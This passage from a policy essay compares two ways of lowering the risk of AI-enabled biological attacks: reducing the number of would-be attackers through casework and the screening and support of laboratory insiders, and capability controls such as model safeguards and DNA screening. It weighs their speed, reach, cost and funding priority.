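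In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg treat the risk of extinction as the chance that a disaster gets past prevention, then past the response to it, and finally past humanity's ability to recover. Because these chances multiply, halving any of them halves the risk. They therefore suggest comparing how many times a given effort could halve each one. The same reasoning works for the number of attackers and their chance of success.

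Undoing a tenfold increase takes 3.3 halvings. The casework in the example cuts the pool by 10%, which equals 0.15 of a halving. The controls in the forecasting study lowered the estimated risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, which equals 1.9 halvings. That last figure may be much too high, but it would have to be more than ten times too high for the casework to reduce risk as much as the controls.

These calculations leave out ways in which one approach changes how well the other works, a limit that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis. The most important of these probably involves how long an attack takes to prepare. Suppose a relative, colleague or supplier has a 5% chance of noticing in each month of an attacker's preparations. Over 12 months, the chance that somebody notices is 46%. If AI shortened the work to three months, it would fall to 14%. Controls that keep the work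 slow therefore preserve opportunities for other people to intervene, provided that those who notice tell someone who can act.

### Speed, reach and coverage

The approaches also differ in whom they affect and how quickly.

| | Reducing the number of would-be attackers | Capability controls |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for casework, a decade or more for work with children | Weeks or months for a change to a model's safeguards |
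| Geographic reach | Usually one country | Users of the model in every country |
| Main costs | Staff time, and harm to people wrongly suspected | Building the safeguards, and lost usefulness for harmless users |
| Unskilled individuals | Reaches those whom somebody notices | Strong until they find an unprotected model |
| Skilled insiders | Possible through their employers | Weak, because they have legitimate access |
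| Organised groups | May persuade some members to leave | Slow a group down, but it can pool skills or pose as a real company |
| States | No obvious effect | Little effect |
| Once open-weight models catch up | Still works | Model safeguards lose most of their value, but DNA screening does not |

A prevention programme's geographic reach matters most for contagious weapons. A British programme that prevents shootings protects people in Britain, whatever happens elsewhere, but a pandemic started abroad can still reach them. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if would-be attackers are spread evenly, a programme that dissuaded all of those in Britain would reduce the worldwide risk of a deliberate pandemic by less than 1%.

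Prevention is also slow because people keep joining the pool. Suppose it contains 1,000 people, and each year 100 join and a tenth of the members leave. A programme that cut the number joining by 10% would leave 990 people after one year and 959 after five. The pool would take about 20 years to fall close to its new level of 900, while AI developers release new models every few months.

Prevention has the advantage of not depending on which models exist. Zhang points out that releasing an open-weight model is irreversible. A prevention programme would still work after such a release, though it would have to continue indefinitely because new would-be attackers would keep emerging.

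The burdens of the two approaches are hard to compare because they fall on different people. Prevent receives about £90 million a year from the British counter-terrorism budget. A safeguard that wasted a dollar's worth of time for each of 100 million users would cost society roughly as much, but no government would have to pay for it. A programme like Prevent wrongly suspects far fewer people than a model refuses to answer, but those people may suffer much more.

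Neither approach does much about governments. Chan and colleagues expect AI to give states less relative uplift than other actors, because states already have experts, but even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff, proprietary data and advanced laboratories. Bostrom is more hopeful about changing the intentions of states than those of the apocalyptic residual, because making a few powerful governments more peaceful would be easier than persuading nearly everyone in the residual. Changing the intentions of states is a task for diplomacy, and casework doesn't help with it.

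### Screening and supporting skilled insiders

Prevention looks most promising where the people who could do the most harm are few and have employers who already know them. As the earlier model of attack steps showed, *Who Should We Fear More* points to highly capable actors as the most likely source of a difficult biological attack. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin takes a compatible view in CTC Sentinel (2022), a US Military Academy journal, arguing that the most significant new biological risks come largely from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives, proxies of hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly. Controls on AI are weak against such scientists because they already have the knowledge.

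Bostrom is generally pessimistic about changing people's motives, but he makes an exception for the few people able to use a dangerous technology when it is new. Such a technology might at first need special equipment and considerable skill, so for several years perhaps only biologists in one type of laboratory could use it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could make "a meaningful dent" in the risk during that time, and governments could use the delay to prepare protections that would still work once the technology spread.

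One reason a small group is a better target is that a probability close to 100% is often much harder to halve than a smaller one, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, somebody in the world almost certainly does, and halving the residual would not change that. But if one in 100,000 people with access to dangerous pathogens would want to cause mass harm, a workforce of 9,000 people with that access would have about an 8.6% chance of including at least one of them. Halving the rate would lower that chance to 4.4%.

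The United States already screens a workforce of about this size. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, anyone who works with officially listed pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, has had to pass a Security Risk Assessment, in which the FBI searches its databases for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, reported that 8,902 people had active assessments in 2024 and that it denied access to 18.

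So few refusals could mean that the check is too lenient, or that laboratories reject unsuitable people before they apply. The National Academies' *Issues Related to Personnel Reliability* considers both explanations for earlier figures, in which the programme rejected 192 of 31,349 applications. Nobody can tell which is right without knowing how many dangerous people apply.

Stricter tests would face the base-rate problem even in a group this small. The National Academies illustrate it with a lie-detector test on 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. If examiners make the test sensitive enough to catch eight spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail. If they limit the false alarms to about 40, eight of the ten spies pass. An employer with plenty of applicants might accept some unfair rejections, but hardly anyone may be able to replace an experienced virologist, and many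 of these scientists work on vaccines and treatments.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, considered whether to require fuller checks nationwide, possibly including psychological and lie-detector tests. In *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), it found "very little evidence" that many of these assessments could identify insiders who pose a threat, and advised against a national programme. It feared that heavy checks would drive talented researchers into other fields or abroad. The checks might also isolate those who stayed from other scientists, which could make an insider attack more likely.

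That last fear is plausible but speculative. The National Academies found no clear evidence that screening changes how successful applicants later behave. They also worried about complacency. A company that starts testing applicants for honesty may switch off its security cameras, and theft may then go up. Laboratory managers could make the same mistake by assuming that everyone who has passed the FBI's check is safe.

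### Support after hiring

Checks on applicants cannot detect a grievance that develops ten years later. The National Academies note that the people behind several major American terrorism and espionage cases had passed screening. They have more hope for measures taken after hiring, because people who turn against an employer rarely act without warning. They say laboratories should train staff to recognise the signs, give them a way to report worries about themselves or a colleague, and offer help before anyone has done something wrong. Unions representing American pilots and flight attendants already run such reporting systems.

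For example, a scientist going through a divorce might start sleeping at the laboratory and talking about making his managers suffer. A colleague could tell a confidential adviser. The laboratory might then suspend his access to dangerous pathogens, give him other work and help him see a psychiatrist. The colleague would be much less likely to speak up if a report always ended a career. At the time of the National Academies' study, US rules permanently excluded anyone with a disqualifying offence, however old, and allowed appeals only over factual errors. The National Academies recommended letting people explain the circumstances.

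This is the same combination of help and restriction that threat assessment teams use. Unlike a Channel mentor who meets a stranger for six sessions, the employer sees the person every day, has a reason to stay in contact, and can remove the means of attack without involving the police.

However, there is no direct evidence that it prevents attacks. Registered laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, and the Federal Select Agent Program passed 14 security matters to the FBI. But an inventory may not reveal a theft, because a scientist can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample. Attacks by laboratory insiders are also so rare that decades without one would prove little. ASPR's *Personnel Reliability*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, says such measures can reduce the insider threat but not eliminate it.

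### Trusted users of AI

When an AI company reserves its most capable model for verified users, it creates a group much like the staff of these laboratories. The two approaches then complement each other, because limiting access replaces an anonymous public with a list of people whom someone can check and support. That work, in turn, makes limited access safer.

Experience in laboratories suggests that AI companies should not rely on a user's initial verification. They could require every approved organisation to put someone in charge of access, give staff a confidential way to raise concerns, and quickly suspend a user if a colleague is worried about them. The organisation would have to do most of the work, because an AI company sees only what a user types.

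The benefit would shrink as access widened. If one trusted user in 100,000 wanted to cause mass harm, a group of 10,000 would contain 0.1 such people on average, and a group of a million would contain ten. At $1,000 per user each year, checks and support would cost $10 million a year for the smaller group and $1 billion for the larger one. Companies have commercial reasons to approve more customers, so a scheme that began with a few hundred laboratories could gradually lose the small size that made it workable.

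It would also last only until an unrestricted model caught up. Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens would still need support after that, because their access to the pathogens does not depend on AI.

### Prevention as part of adapting to AI

Bernardi and colleagues' framework for adapting to AI capabilities that have already spread includes avoidance, which makes harmful use less likely; defence, which prevents the initial damage from harmful use; and remedy, which limits the damage that follows. For a deliberate epidemic, defence might mean using air purifiers to prevent the first infections, and remedy might mean treating patients and containing the spread. DNA screening counts as avoidance because it restricts a material the attacker needs and leaves the AI model unchanged.

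Reducing the number of would-be attackers fits the framework less well. For terrorists who use AI to attack power grids or hospitals, the forms of avoidance Bernardi and colleagues suggest are international justice agreements and better detection of intrusions. Neither is meant to change what the terrorists want. A job or psychiatric treatment could count as avoidance because it makes violence less attractive by comparison, but that would broaden a category built around blocking and deterring people.

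Prevention may work on some attackers whom deterrence cannot stop, such as those who are willing to die. Bostrom argues that punishment would not deter everyone in the apocalyptic residual, even if the authorities were certain to catch them. Someone who cannot be deterred might still lose interest in killing if his circumstances or beliefs changed, although the people hardest to deter may also be the hardest to help.

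Bernardi and colleagues want society to adapt in a continuing cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They recommend that companies release powerful models in stages to allow time for this. A six-month delay would leave enough time to train threat assessment teams or set up a reporting line for laboratory staff, but not for slower work such as school programmes.

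Prevention is particularly weak at the last step in the cycle. Engineers can measure how much virus an air purifier removes from a room, and testers can order disguised DNA to see whether a supplier notices. No comparable test can show that mentoring has prevented an epidemic. A government that funds only what it can measure will tend to neglect prevention, even where it works.

### Where the next pound should go

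Money for prevention might do more good elsewhere. If *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* is right that technological limits are the main thing holding back large numbers of would-be attackers, a prevention programme would still leave enough of them to cause a catastrophe. Defences such as vaccines also protect people from natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks by states.

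When overall risk is the product of several factors, a funder should spend the next pound wherever it achieves the largest proportional reduction. Suppose £10 million would cut the risk of a deliberate epidemic by 5% if spent on DNA screening, but by 0.1% if spent on casework. Screening would then be 50 times better value for reducing that risk.

Diminishing returns justify funding prevention eventually, but give little reason to fund it first. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect each layer of defence to become more expensive to improve as people make the easy improvements, so a large enough budget should cover every layer. They also accept that a small budget may run out before it is worth spreading. In the example, casework would be worth funding only when another £10 million for screening reduced the risk by less than 0.1%.

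Casework and threat assessment exist mainly to prevent shootings, stabbings and bombings, which DNA screening and vaccines do not address, and governments already pay for them. They are worth funding even if they don't prevent epidemics, and any effect on larger attacks is an additional benefit. Cutting them would not necessarily free up money for biosecurity either, since the budgets belong to different departments.

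The choice is more pressing for a foundation or government office whose only aim is to prevent AI-enabled catastrophes. It should generally prefer controls and defences to broad prevention or casework with the public. Support for skilled insiders is the possible exception. At £1,000 a person, a scheme for everyone with an active US assessment would cost about £9 million a year. Nobody has measured what proportion of the risk of a deliberate epidemic comes from insiders, or how much the scheme would reduce it. But if insiders accounted for a fifth of that risk, and the scheme cut the risk from them by a quarter, it would reduce the total by 5%, as much as the DNA screening in the example.
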